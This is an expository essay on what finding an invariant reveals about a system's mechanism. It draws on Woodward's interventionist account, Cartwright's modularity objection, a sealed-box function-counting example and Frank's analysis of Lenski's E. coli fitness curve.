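# Invariants and mechanisms: what finding an invariant tells us about how a system works

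## What invariants and mechanisms are

An invariant is something that stays the same while other things change. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, and two billiard balls have the same total momentum just before and just after they collide. A mechanism is a set of organised parts whose activities and interactions produce some phenomenon, as the muscle and valves of a heart pump blood. Scientists often find an invariant first and argue from it to a mechanism, because it is usually easier to observe what a system does than how it does it. How good that argument is depends on the kind of invariant and on what they want to explain.

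Suppose an investigator has a sealed box with two dials and a display. She sets the dials to 3 and 5, then to 5 and 3, and the display shows the same number both times. She tries a thousand other pairs, and the order never matters. A box that adds its inputs would behave this way. So would a box that multiplies them, one that returns the larger of the two, one that looks up its answer in a stored table with the same entry for both orders of each pair, and one that always shows 0.

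She has learned that the box does not subtract the second number from the first (though it might return the size of the difference) and does not simply repeat the first number. But the finding gives her no reason to prefer adding to multiplying, and a very large number of rules remain possible even for a small box. It also doesn't help her decide whether the box calculates its answers or looks them up in a table.

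### The basic terms

A transformation is a specified change to a system, its inputs or its description, such as swapping the two numbers given to an adding box or rotating an image. An invariant is a property, quantity or relation that stays the same under a stated set of transformations. The set has to be stated because invariance is always relative to particular transformations. For example, the output of an adding box stays the same when the inputs are swapped, but not when both are doubled.

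The explanandum is the thing to be explained, stated precisely enough to say what would count as a different outcome. "How does the box work?" is too vague. "Why does the box show 8 for 3 and 5?" is better, since 7 or 15 would have been a different outcome. "Why does the order never matter?" is a separate explanandum, and a different outcome would be a pair of numbers whose order did matter. Someone could answer the question about 8 by pointing to an entry in a table without knowing why the whole table is symmetrical. The explanandum also determines what belongs to the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) states that all mechanisms are mechanisms of some phenomenon, and that a part is inside or outside the mechanism according to its relevance to that phenomenon. For example, the paint on the box is not part of the mechanism that adds.

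A "why" question can ask for two different things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates questions about the causal history of a phenomenon (how do children come to be able to recall episodes from their past?) from questions about its make-up (how do people encode such memories?). For the box, the causal history would include the designer and the factory, but the investigator with the dials wants to know about the make-up.

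Even then she has to decide how much detail she wants. The box's function is which output goes with which input. Its algorithm is the sequence of steps that produces the output. A box can add by counting up one unit at a time, or by working column by column and carrying. A realisation is a particular physical or computational way of producing a behaviour. Brass wheels and transistors, for example, can be two realisations of the same column-by-column procedure. These distinctions follow the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 described a mechanism at three levels, which were the function it computes, the algorithm and the hardware. Marr held that one can study the function independently of the hardware. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that others disagree, because they think knowledge of the algorithm and hardware should count when judging an explanation of the function.

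The compatible class of an invariant is the set of all mechanisms that would show it. Adding, multiplying and the symmetrical table all belong to the compatible class of the swap result. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well, as the investigator's thousand pairs do.

To learn more, she would have to change something inside the box. An intervention is a change made to one variable from outside, so that any effect on another variable comes through the first. A system relies on a quantity if changing that quantity inside it, with the rest held fixed, changes the behaviour in the way the proposed mechanism predicts. Suppose she opens the box, finds a counter that seems to hold a running total, and adds 1 to it halfway through a calculation. If the displayed answer is then 1 too high, the box relies on the counter. If the answer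 is unchanged, the counter may track the sum without contributing to the answer.

### Three accounts of a mechanism

Philosophers of science agree that mechanisms have organised parts but disagree about what joins one part to the next. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Its standard example is the signal between two nerve cells. One cell releases molecules, the molecules diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors, and the second cell's voltage changes. The molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. In a diagram of the mechanism as A→B→C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation is incomplete if a biologist cannot name that activity.

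Stuart Glennan proposed in 1996 that a mechanism produces its behaviour through the interaction of parts "according to direct causal laws". Machamer and colleagues object that biologists rarely have such laws. For instance, no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, yet this binding is an essential step in many mechanisms. They add that describing mechanisms in terms of laws and interactions leaves out how the parts bring about change.

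Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, agrees about laws and wants something more general than a list of activities. He gives necessary conditions for a representation to be an acceptable model of a mechanism. It must describe an organised set of parts and supply, for each part, a generalisation that is invariant under interventions. Those generalisations must be separately changeable, so that one could alter the behaviour of one part without changing the others (he calls this modularity). The model must also show how the overall output would vary if someone changed the input to a part, or the part itself.

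His simplest illustration is a block sliding down a slope at angle φ. Gravity pulls the block along the slope with a force mg sin φ. Friction resists with a force μN, where N is the force pressing the block against the surface, equal to mg cos φ, and μ is a number that depends on the two surfaces. The acceleration is therefore

a = g sin φ − μg cos φ.

Greasing the slope lowers μ but doesn't change the gravitational term. Moving the apparatus to a place with weaker gravity changes both g and N, but friction still equals μ times N. Because changing one component doesn't change the rule for the other, we can work out what the block would do in situations nobody has tried.

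Changing one part of a system separately can help distinguish between mechanisms that would produce the same observed regularity, as a case from molecular biology shows. The bacterium *E. coli* makes certain enzymes only when lactose is present. François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained this by a regulatory gene that makes a repressor protein. The repressor attaches to the DNA and stops the cell from reading the enzyme genes, and a substance formed from lactose disables the repressor. Another possible explanation is that lactose switches the enzyme genes on directly. The two explanations predict the same behaviour in a normal cell, but Woodward points out that their predictions differ when the regulatory gene is defective. Jacob and Monod's model predicts that the cell will then make the enzymes with or without lactose, and such mutants do. The direct-switch explanation gives no reason to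 expect this.

Woodward also uses the example against Machamer, Darden and Craver. Lactose brings about enzyme production by disabling something that was preventing it. Energy does not obviously pass from the lactose to the enzymes, and their relation fits none of the types of basic activity that Machamer, Darden and Craver list. But changing whether lactose is present can still change whether the cell makes the enzymes.

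The three accounts have since moved closer together. By 2002 Glennan had replaced "laws" with invariant generalisations that relate changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many writers now accept a minimal definition, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. This definition does not require modularity or regularity, so it includes mechanisms that work only once. It matches the sense given at the start, and Woodward's account is best read as a stricter standard that some mechanisms meet.

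### Four things that go by the name "invariant"

The sealed box has a symmetry of behaviour. The transformation acts on the inputs and the output stays put.

A conserved quantity is a number you can compute from a system's state at any moment, and it remains constant as time passes rather than as someone transforms the inputs. When a pendulum swings with almost no friction, for example, its height and speed change while its total energy stays the same.

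Woodward uses "invariant" in another sense, to mean a generalisation that continues to hold under interventions. For example, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far someone stretches it. The extension and the force change, but the relation between them stays the same.

People also call a feature invariant when different realisations share it. An abacus and a pocket calculator can both add 5 and 7 to get 12, and both may carry from one column to the next, although they share no physical parts. The transformation here is replacing one device with the other, so we cannot tell from a shared feature which device is in use.

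Walsh (2013), in *Varieties of Invariance*, extends the term to the relation between a mechanism and its effect, and argues that statistical and teleological explanations rest on other invariances. Woodward's sense is the closest to how people talk about mechanisms, but it is also the easiest to misapply, so it needs explaining.

### Woodward's invariance

The account begins with an ideal experiment, in which someone changes X to find out whether X causes Y. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, lists four conditions that the change must meet to count as an intervention. A drug trial, where X is taking the drug and Y is recovery, shows why each condition is needed.

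- The intervention must change the value of X for the individual in question, and the change in X must be due entirely to the intervention. Assigning a patient to the treatment has to result in that patient's getting the drug.
- The generalisation under test must predict that this change in X makes a difference to Y.
- The intervention must affect Y only through X. If patients learn that they are in the treatment group and recover because they feel hopeful, the assignment has reached recovery by another route.
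- The intervention must not correlate with other causes of Y, as it would if the healthier patients got the drug.

The last two conditions do not apply to causes that lie on the path from X to Y. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, the bacterium's death will be correlated with the assignment, but this does not disqualify the assignment as an intervention. A natural event that meets the conditions also counts as an intervention, even if no people are involved.

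A generalisation is invariant in Woodward's sense if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on its variables. The association between low barometer readings and storms is not invariant. Low atmospheric pressure causes both, so they reliably occur together, but the association would disappear if someone fixed the needle at a high or low reading chosen by a random number generator.

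The conditions use causal words such as "affect" and "cause", so Woodward accepts that he cannot reduce causation to anything non-causal. He denies that this makes his account viciously circular. To say what counts as an intervention on X, we need causal facts about the intervention and the other causes of Y, but we do not need to know already whether X causes Y.

The spring shows what "some but not all" amounts to. Hooke's law for a particular sort of spring is

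F = −kX,

where X is the extension, F is the force with which the spring pulls back, and k is a constant for springs of that sort. If k is 200 newtons per metre, stretching the spring by 5 centimetres gives a force of 10 newtons and stretching it by 10 centimetres gives 20. Stretch it much too far and the proportion fails, and the spring may break. Extreme temperatures can upset it too. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, nevertheless counts the formula as invariant, because within a certain range of extensions it correctly gives the force that would result from any extension an experimenter chose. Within that range one can also use it to explain why the spring pulls as hard as it does.

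There is thus a threshold and, above it, a scale. The barometer generalisation falls below the threshold. Hooke's law is above it but not far up the scale, and the fundamental laws of physics are near the top. Some comparisons on the scale are straightforward. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, breaks down when the attraction between molecules becomes important. The van der Waals equation, which for one mole of gas reads

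(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT,

has corrections for that attraction and for the size of the molecules. It holds wherever the ideal gas law holds and in some further circumstances, so its range of invariance properly contains the other. For most pairs of generalisations neither range contains the other, and then, Woodward says, scientists go by which changes matter in their own field. Physicists expect a fundamental law to hold when the whole system moves to another place. Microeconomists do not much mind if brain surgery would disrupt their generalisations about choice, but they mind a great deal if new information about prices would.

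A generalisation above the threshold can describe a fully causal relation between a system's input and output without revealing the mechanism that connects them. Woodward borrows an example from Trygve Haavelmo, a founder of econometrics. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find a very accurate relation between the position of the pedal and the car's top speed. The relation survives interventions on the pedal, and a driver can use it. But it fails when the car climbs a hill or somebody adjusts the carburettor, and, in Haavelmo's words, it "leaves the whole inner mechanism of a car in complete mystery".

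A relationship can also be invariant without being a law of nature. Philosophers have traditionally required laws to have no exceptions, apply widely and not refer to particular objects or places. The spring formula fails the first two requirements. Woodward remarks that it could still be highly invariant if the universe contained only one such spring, because invariance concerns what would happen to that spring if someone stretched it, not how many other springs behave the same way. Gregor Mendel's rule that each gene of a pair ends up in half of an organism's reproductive cells has known exceptions, and it holds as widely as it does only because of past natural selection. Woodward argues that biologists can still use the rule to explain changes in a given population, as long as it would continue to hold there when gene frequencies and fitnesses change.

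A law may also fail to be invariant in Woodward's sense. "No material object can accelerate from below the speed of light to above it" may well be a law, but it is not invariant because it only excludes a certain change and does not relate a change in one variable to a change in another.

### Where the shared word misleads

The investigator with the box might reason as follows. She changed the inputs, so she intervened. The output stayed the same, so she has found something invariant under intervention. Woodward holds that generalisations invariant under intervention describe causal relations, and that models of mechanisms consist of such generalisations. Therefore she has found a piece of the mechanism.

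The argument goes wrong where it moves from her sense of "invariant" to Woodward's. Under his second condition, a change counts as an intervention for testing a generalisation only if the generalisation predicts that something else will change as a result. "Swapping the inputs leaves the output alone" predicts no such change, so no intervention, in the technical sense, can test it. It resembles an example Woodward takes from Wesley Salmon, that no man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. That statement has no exceptions, but it does not explain why a given man is not pregnant, since he would not be pregnant without the pills either. The swap experiment does establish a negative causal fact, that the order of the inputs makes no difference to the output, but it does not identify anything on which the output depends.

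With the spring, the relation persists while the force changes at every step, whereas with the box, the output itself persists. To get a generalisation of Woodward's kind out of the box, the investigator would have to run another experiment. She could start by setting both dials to 2. An adding box and a multiplying box would both show 4, and swapping the numbers would change nothing in either. If she then turned the first dial to 3, the adding box would show 5 and the multiplying box 6. "Raising the first number by one raises the output by one" is a true causal claim about the adding box and a false one about the multiplying box. She could not have found out which box she had by swapping the numbers. Even this better generalisation connects only the dials with the display, just as Haavelmo's example connects only the pedal with the speed.

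A symmetry can hold throughout the universe without a corresponding causal relation. Every region of space contains background radiation at a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, so regions are interchangeable with respect to this generalisation. Woodward uses the case to distinguish mere stability from invariance. If someone could alter the radiation in one region, the radiation elsewhere would not change, because conditions in the very early universe are the common cause of the radiation in every region. The temperature in one region therefore cannot be explained by the temperature in the others.

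This separation also applies to physical laws, although Woodward describes their symmetries as requirements of invariance. Newton's law of gravitation still holds after someone moves or rotates the whole system, but it is invariant in the causal sense because it also gives the force that would result from changing the masses or the distance between them. Holding under changes in the surroundings is not enough. "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes" would remain true however Mars moved, but it would become false if someone put a penny in the pocket, because the penny would not turn into a dime.

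### Whether the parts must be separately changeable

Separate changeability has met more resistance than any other condition in Woodward's account of mechanism. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that causal systems often lack it. In her toaster example, a catch releases a lever, whose movement pushes the rack open and breaks the electrical circuit. Because the rack is bolted to the lever, it must move exactly as the lever does while the toaster is in working order, and there seems to be no separate cause that could move the rack alone. Yet the lever plainly causes the rack to move. Cartwright also argues that if causation required every link to be open to separate influence, nobody could build a bomb that was impossible to defuse, or a device sealed in a vacuum so that no one could affect one step without affecting all of them. We would have to conclude either that such devices are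 impossible, which is hard to believe, or that what happens inside them is not causation, which is even harder to believe.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics who has worked with Woodward, argues in defence that the lever is not the complete cause of either effect. A complete cause includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances, and two effects of the same lever will not share all of these. The bolts, for example, help to move the rack but have nothing to do with the circuit. Cartwright answers that the bolts are part of what makes the device a toaster of this design, rather than another cause at work within it, and that no causal law links levers in general with racks in general. She adds that disturbances tend to destroy the relation between cause and effect altogether, whereas the requirement is for a factor that can set the effect to any value in its range.

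Cartwright mainly attacks the claim that each effect has a cause all its own. Woodward's 2002 paper has a somewhat different requirement, that one can change the rule governing one part without changing the rules for the others. The toaster looks less troublesome for this requirement, because removing the bolts stops the rack from following the lever, but the lever still breaks the circuit. Cartwright discusses this requirement only briefly, saying that she sees no grounds for assuming that the right alternative arrangements are always possible.

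Woodward requires only that the changes be possible in principle, so the device's sealed casing is no objection. What matters is how the parts would respond if someone could reach them. He also argues that if any change to one supposed part automatically alters the rules for another, the system has been wrongly divided into parts. This seems a reasonable answer, but if every apparent failure of modularity shows only that somebody divided the system wrongly, it is hard to say what could count against the modularity requirement. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, later granted that Cartwright's comments had exposed gaps in a related argument of theirs and set out to rebuild it, though they remained unpersuaded by some of her criticisms of the tie between causation and manipulation.

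Cartwright's cases cast doubt on whether a mechanism must have separately changeable parts, and the minimal definition rightly leaves the matter open. Herbert Simon's idea of near-decomposability offers a middle course, in which interactions within a system's components are stronger than interactions between them. The requirement is harder to give up when we are trying to find out which mechanism a system has. The normal behaviour of the cell did not distinguish Jacob and Monod's repressor from a direct switch, but a change to one gene did. Woodward thinks that proposed mechanisms in mechanics and molecular biology often meet this requirement. He is much less confident about psychology, where researchers draw diagrams of boxes joined by arrows but seldom provide convincing evidence that anyone could change what happens in one box without changing the others.

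## The argument that an invariant fixes a class and not a mechanism

Swapping the two numbers never changed the display of the sealed box, and boxes with quite different insides would have given the same result. A general argument explains why this is the usual outcome:

1. A mechanism determines how the system behaves.
2. The behaviour determines whether the invariant holds.
3. More than one mechanism can produce the same behaviour, and more than one behaviour can show the same invariant.

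Someone who knows only that the invariant holds therefore knows only that the system has one of the mechanisms in the compatible class.

Writing the argument as two maps makes it easier to check. Let M be the set of candidate mechanisms and B the set of possible behaviours. The map β takes each mechanism to the behaviour it produces. The map ι takes each behaviour to 1 if the invariant holds and to 0 if it does not:

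M —β→ B —ι→ {0, 1}

The preimage of a value is the set of everything that a map takes to that value. The compatible class C is the preimage of 1 under the two maps together:

C = {m in M : ι(β(m)) = 1}.

If a mechanism works partly by chance, its behaviour is a set of probabilities for the outputs, and the argument goes through as before.

C has exactly one member when only one behaviour that the candidates can produce shows the invariant, and only one candidate produces that behaviour. This can happen even if both maps are many-to-one overall, because a map can take a thousand things to 0 and a single thing to 1. So someone has to check the third premise for each invariant. Whether it holds also depends on M. If the only candidates were one adding box and one subtracting box, the swap result would show which one was in use.

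### Counting the functions that remain

A small example shows how quickly invariants can narrow the class and where the narrowing stops. Arithmetic modulo 5 uses only the numbers 0 to 4 and wraps around like a five-hour clock, so 3 + 4 = 2. Suppose a box has two dials, a and b, and a display, each limited to these five numbers. The dials have 25 combined settings, and the display could show any of five numbers for each, so there are 5²⁵ possible functions f(a, b).

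| What the investigator has found | Functions left |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5²⁵, about 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Swapping a and b leaves the output the same | 5¹⁵, about 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves the output the same | 5⁵ = 3,125 |
| Raising a by 1 raises the output by 1 | 5 |
| The output for (0, 0) is 0 | 1 |

Five of the 25 settings have the same number on both dials. The other 20 form ten swapped pairs, and the two settings in each pair must now share an output, so 15 outputs can be chosen freely.

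Raising one dial and lowering the other keeps the sum a + b the same modulo 5. Starting from (0, 3), repeating the move gives (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 0), (4, 4) and then (0, 3) again. The 25 settings fall into five rings, one for each sum, and the output must be constant on each ring. Repeating the move enough times also turns (a, b) into (b, a), so all 3,125 remaining functions have the swap symmetry. An investigator who had found the second invariant first would have learned nothing more by then testing the swap.

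The next finding is a generalisation of Woodward's kind, relating a change in the dial to a change in the display. The functions that satisfy both it and the earlier conditions are f(a, b) = a + b + c, where c is one of the five numbers. The last line of the table is a single reading that shows c is 0, so the box computes a + b.

With a box this small, she could simply have read the display at all 25 settings. Invariants are more useful when there are too many inputs to try, but then she has to assume that a pattern she found in a sample also holds for the rest.

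Knowing the function does not tell her the algorithm. The box might store all 25 answers. It might add in the ordinary way and subtract 5 whenever the total reaches 5 or more. It might start at a and step around the ring b times, or turn a pointer through a/5 of a circle and then another b/5. These procedures agree on every input, so no further invariant of the function could separate them. The question of which algorithm is being used also arises for neural networks trained on this sum. Timing the box might help, since stepping takes longer when b is larger and looking up an answer need not. But she would then be counting timing as part of the box's behaviour, and fewer mechanisms share both the same answers and the same timing.

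### What the finding does to the odds

Counting functions treats them all as equally likely, which no investigator believes. Bayes' theorem gives a version of the argument that allows for her prior opinions. For two mechanisms m₁ and m₂, and the finding I that the invariant holds,

P(m₁ | I) / P(m₂ | I) = [P(m₁) / P(m₂)] × [P(I | m₁) / P(I | m₂)].

If both mechanisms entail the invariant, both probabilities in the last bracket are 1, so finding the invariant does not change the odds between the two mechanisms.

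Suppose that, before swapping anything, she gives a 40% chance to a box that adds by stepping, 20% to one that adds from a stored table, 10% to one that multiplies and 30% to one that subtracts. The swap result rules out subtraction. Dividing the other figures by the remaining 70% gives about 57%, 29% and 14%. Adding by stepping rises from 40% to 57% only because subtraction has been ruled out. The ratio among the three survivors is still 4 : 2 : 1, so the result doesn't favor stepping over the other two.

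The odds do change if one of the rivals merely permits the invariant. One such rival is that somebody filled in the table at random. A random table could be symmetrical, but ten pairs of entries would have to match. Each pair has a one in five chance of matching, so the chance that all ten match is about one in 9.8 million. Even if she had thought a random table a thousand times more likely than an adder, the swap result would leave the adder nearly ten thousand times more likely. An unexpected invariant can therefore be very good evidence that something in the system produces it, without being evidence about which of the possible mechanisms does so.

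### Frank's case against matching models

In *Generative models versus underlying symmetries to explain biological pattern*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2014) complains that his colleagues typically build a detailed model, show that it reproduces an observed pattern, and seldom ask how many other models would also reproduce it. His example comes from Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli*. Twelve populations descended from one ancestor live in flasks where glucose is the scarce resource. Each day the researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, which allows about 6.6 generations of growth. They measure fitness by letting the evolved bacteria compete with a reference strain and taking the ratio of their growth rates.

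In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported that average fitness w rises with time t as

w = (1 + bt)ᵃ.

With t in generations, the best fit has b = 0.00515 and a = 0.0950. The predicted fitness relative to the ancestor is about 1.66 after 40,000 generations and 1.72 after 60,000, and it has no upper limit. A competing curve, w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431), levels off at about 1.70. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested both curves with more than 1,100 new competitions. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, nine populations gained 5.1% on average, where the first curve predicted 3.9% and the second 1.3%. The first curve slightly underestimates the gain but is clearly the better of the two.

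The invariant here is a relation between fitness and time. Frank's transformation replaces one model of evolution with another that yields the same curve. He calls the set of such models a symmetry, and it is the compatible class described above.

He derives the curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest value in a sample. Treat new mutants as random draws, and suppose that the population's fitness at any time is that of the best mutant to have spread so far. Let F(y) be the chance that a single draw exceeds y. The chance that the best of n draws, Mₙ, falls below y is

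P(Mₙ < y) = [1 − F(y)]ⁿ.

For any fixed y this shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, as long as some draws can exceed y, so Frank raises the bar along with the sample. Suppose the chance of very fit mutants falls off as a power law, F(y) = y^(−1/a). Raising the bar from y to nᵃy then divides the chance of clearing it by n, and

P(Mₙ < nᵃy) = [1 − F(y)/n]ⁿ → exp(−y^(−1/a)).

The right-hand side does not contain n, so the typical best draw must grow in proportion to nᵃ. If the number of draws starts at 1 and rises steadily with time, then n = 1 + bt, which gives the observed curve. With a = 0.095, each doubling of the number of draws improves the best one by about 7%. Each doubling takes longer than the last, which is why evolution slows down.

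Frank assumes only that very fit mutants are rare, that their frequency falls off as a power law and that the number of draws rises steadily. He uses no facts about *E. coli*'s genes or metabolism, or about how one mutation alters the effect of another. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski had offered a much more detailed model, in which a helpful mutation helps less the fitter the bacterium already is, and lineages with different helpful mutations compete. Frank argues that this model's success in matching the curve gives little reason to believe its details, though he does not claim that the model is wrong.

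The bell curve is a familiar parallel. The total of many small independent effects roughly follows a bell curve whatever the separate effects look like, as long as a few of them don't dominate. The curve depends only on the mean and variance of the total. Biologists know this, so they rarely propose a detailed mechanism to explain a bell curve, and Frank thinks they should be equally cautious about other common patterns. He made the general case in *The common patterns of nature* (2009). *Invariance in ecological pattern* (2019) goes further, arguing that common patterns are widespread exactly because so many different processes lead to the same simple invariances.

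That last claim seems too strong as a general rule. Mendel's three-to-one ratio appears in peas, flies and mice because they inherited much the same way of sorting chromosomes. A pattern can be common because many mechanisms produce it or because one mechanism is common, and we can't tell which from how often the pattern appears.

### What the fitness curve excludes

Frank's assumptions are not empty. If there were a largest possible benefit, the best draw would approach a ceiling and would not keep growing as nᵃ. The shape of the tail can also show up in the course of evolution. John and Seetharaman (2016), in *Exploiting the Adaptation Dynamics to Predict the Distribution of Beneficial Fitness Effects*, simulated populations in which each genotype's fitness was independent of its neighbours'. The gain from one successful mutation to the next shrank when the distribution had an upper limit,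 stayed nearly constant when the tail was exponential and grew when it was a power law. (The scale matters in such comparisons. A power law in fitness is an exponential in the logarithm of fitness.)

The curve also rules out any model in which helpful mutations of the same sizes keep arriving at the same rate and their effects add up, because the logarithm of fitness would then rise in a straight line. Instead, nearly two-thirds of the total gain in the experiment came in the first 5,000 of 50,000 generations.

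The most thorough reply to Frank accepts much of his case. Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, simulated several rival mechanisms and compared the results with the average fitness of six of the twelve populations. In one model, mutations do not interact, and evolution slows because the supply of helpful ones runs down. In another, each genotype's fitness is unrelated to that of its neighbours, so a mutation's effect depends almost entirely on the others present. A third is the diminishing-returns model of Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski. All three can reproduce the curve of average fitness over time. The first and third both passed a test of fit with p-values of about 0.9. These p-values measure whether each model could plausibly have produced the data. They are not odds between the models, but they give no reason to prefer either one.

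This result supports Frank's main point but undermines one of his stronger statements. He writes that the observed pattern contains only the information in his three assumptions. But in the model where the supply runs down, fitness is a running total of many separate contributions, not the best of a growing sample. Good and Desai get the right curve from this model by choosing a suitable initial distribution of effects. Frank's assumptions are therefore sufficient for the curve but not necessary, and we cannot infer even those assumptions from the curve. Frank accepts that other general models could match the pattern and says that this is his point. If so, the class compatible with the curve is larger than the one he describes.

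His treatment also leaves out information in the curve. Many models produce a curve of the form (1 + bt)ᵃ, but the exponent a can differ between them. In the simulations in *How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory*, stronger interactions between genes made fitness grow more slowly. More competition between lineages made fitness grow faster when genes did not interact, but had no effect on the growth rate when they interacted strongly. Whether one detail of a mechanism affects the curve can therefore depend on the other details.

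### When background knowledge leaves one candidate

Scientists seldom reason from an invariant alone, and their other knowledge may leave only one candidate mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination* (2009) gives the example of a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges but leaves open one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and so on. If we also know that the shopper bought some of each and more oranges than apples, the only possibility is four oranges and two apples.

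This is a fair description of much good science, and it is compatible with the argument because background knowledge determines which mechanisms belong to M. The invariant and the background knowledge together may pick out one mechanism even though the invariant alone does not. *Constraint‐Based Reasoning for Search and Explanation* (2016) describes biologists using mathematical constraints in this way, to narrow the space of hypotheses before they look for plausible causal models. The interesting cases are those with rivals that a working scientist would take seriously. One can always add a member to the class by inventing a box that adds, then adds 1, then takes 1 away, but such examples are a poor defence of the argument.

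But elimination can find the right mechanism only if that mechanism is on the list of candidates, and in biology the list often has gaps. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports measurements of five helpful mutations from the early generations of Lenski's experiment. The mutations' effects depended on how common the mutants were in the population, although biologists had considered them helpful under all circumstances in the experiment. Models of such populations usually treat the effect of a mutation as constant, so a biologist who had eliminated all but one of those models would not have considered mechanisms in which the effect varies with frequency.

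Frank thinks knowing the symmetry helps with this problem. Underdetermination by itself means only that rival models may exist. If Frank knew exactly which changes to a model leave the curve unchanged, he would also know how the rivals can differ, and so what to measure next. He admits that these symmetries are often difficult to find and that he has no general method for finding them.

### Describing the mechanism more coarsely

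A critic could also say that the argument sets an unreasonable standard for knowing a mechanism, because every description leaves something out. If "the box responds only to the sum of its inputs" counts as a description of a mechanism, then all 3,125 functions in the third row of the table share that mechanism, and the second invariant identifies it. In terms of the maps, the critic replaces M with a smaller set in which mechanisms that differ only in unimportant ways count as one.

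This is partly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a model explains to the extent that it contains information about how the mechanism actually works, and that how accurate it must be depends on what people want it for. Jacob and Monod's account of the repressor described a mechanism even though it left out almost all of the chemistry.

But their account named parts and described how one part acted on another, whereas "responds only to the sum" describes only the behaviour that stepping, table lookup and a turning pointer have in common. The three need not share any parts. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, reports that philosophers who favour mechanisms think a model of this sort, a single principle linking inputs to outputs, does not explain the biological phenomena that interest them most, because it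 treats the system as a black box.

A fair test is whether someone chose the level of detail independently of the finding. A biologist may decide beforehand that she wants to know whether lactose acts through a repressor or directly, and that she doesn't yet need to know the repressor's shape. If an experiment then rules out everything except repressor mechanisms, she has her answer, even though thousands of more detailed possibilities remain. But if she waits for the result and then defines the mechanism as whatever the remaining candidates share, she has only renamed the class of mechanisms compatible with that result.

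### Complete sets of invariants

Mathematicians call a set of invariants complete if any two objects that agree on all of them count as the same for the purpose at hand. The three side lengths of a triangle are complete, though its area alone is not, because two triangles with the same sides differ at most in where they are and which way they face. The existence of complete sets raises the question of why a scientist could not collect one and arrive at a single mechanism.

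Probability theory has some elegant examples of completeness. Frank (2016), in *Common probability patterns arise from simple invariances*, starts from the requirement that the relative probability of two measurements stays the same when both shift by the same amount:

q(E) / q(E′) = q(E + a) / q(E′ + a).

Here q(E) is the probability associated with a measurement E, and a is the size of the shift. The equation means that moving up the scale by a multiplies every probability by the same factor. For a very small shift, this makes the slope of the curve proportional to its height, q′ = −λq, and the only solutions are exponentials. Since the probabilities must also add up to 1,

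q(E) = λe^(−λE),

where E runs upwards from zero and λ is 1 divided by the average measurement. Stretching the scale changes the average and λ in opposite directions, so the form survives that as well. If E is a squared distance from a centre, which rotation leaves unchanged, the same reasoning gives a bell curve in the distance.

These invariances fix the form of the distribution but not the process that produces it. Physicists first derived the exponential from the energies of colliding particles. The physicist Edwin Jaynes later stressed that the same form appears in economics and biology, where a theory of particles makes little sense. The result also depends on choosing the right scale. The gamma distribution, another common pattern, is shift-invariant on the scale z − α log z, where α is a constant, but not in the measurement z itself. To explain a gamma pattern, Frank says, one must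 explain how some process gives rise to that scale, which the invariance does not do.

The conditions in the modulo 5 table are likewise complete for functions but give no information about algorithms. So a scientist who claims to have a complete set should say what it is complete for. A set complete for mechanisms would have to distinguish between mechanisms that behave identically, which no property of their behaviour can do.

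### Measurements inside the system

An investigator can also examine the machinery inside the box. If she finds a wheel that returns to zero after every sum, she has found an invariant of the machinery that a box with only a stored table would not have. The second premise is then false as stated, because two boxes can behave identically even though this invariant holds in only one of them. Letting ι act directly on M, rather than through B, repairs the premise. The compatible class is still a preimage, but it may be much smaller.

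Good and Desai looked at the bacteria's fitness and also at how many mutations had accumulated in their DNA. Their three models match the same fitness curve but predict different numbers of mutations. If the supply of helpful mutations only runs down, they should accumulate at a steady rate. If the fitness of neighbouring genotypes is unrelated, they should almost stop accumulating early on. With diminishing returns, their number should grow roughly as the square root of time. By generation 40,000, sequenced samples contained about 60 mutations, and Good and Desai estimate that fewer than 30 of these had no effect on fitness. About half the mutations arose after generation 10,000, when fitness was already rising slowly, though they were no longer accumulating quite steadily.

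The simple versions of the first two models could not reproduce this record. The original diminishing-returns model needed wildly unrealistic mutation rates, but a version that capped the size of the benefits remained plausible. A two-phase model, in which some unspecified set of interactions governs the first 10,000 generations and the distribution of mutational effects hardly changes after that, did equally well. Good and Desai expect that even perfect records of fitness and mutation number would probably fit more than one model.

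Frank had to assume a distribution of mutational effects, which later work examined directly. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues disrupted genes throughout the genomes of the ancestor and several evolved strains, and measured how each disruption changed fitness. In strains from generations 2,000 and 15,000 of one population, the fitness gains from helpful disruptions followed an exponential distribution, which is roughly what Frank's power law amounts to on a logarithmic scale. In the ancestor, they clearly did not. His assumption therefore looks reasonable for bacteria that have already adapted, but doubtful for the start of the experiment, when fitness rose fastest. Disruptions mostly knock genes out, so they cover only some of the mutations that matter.

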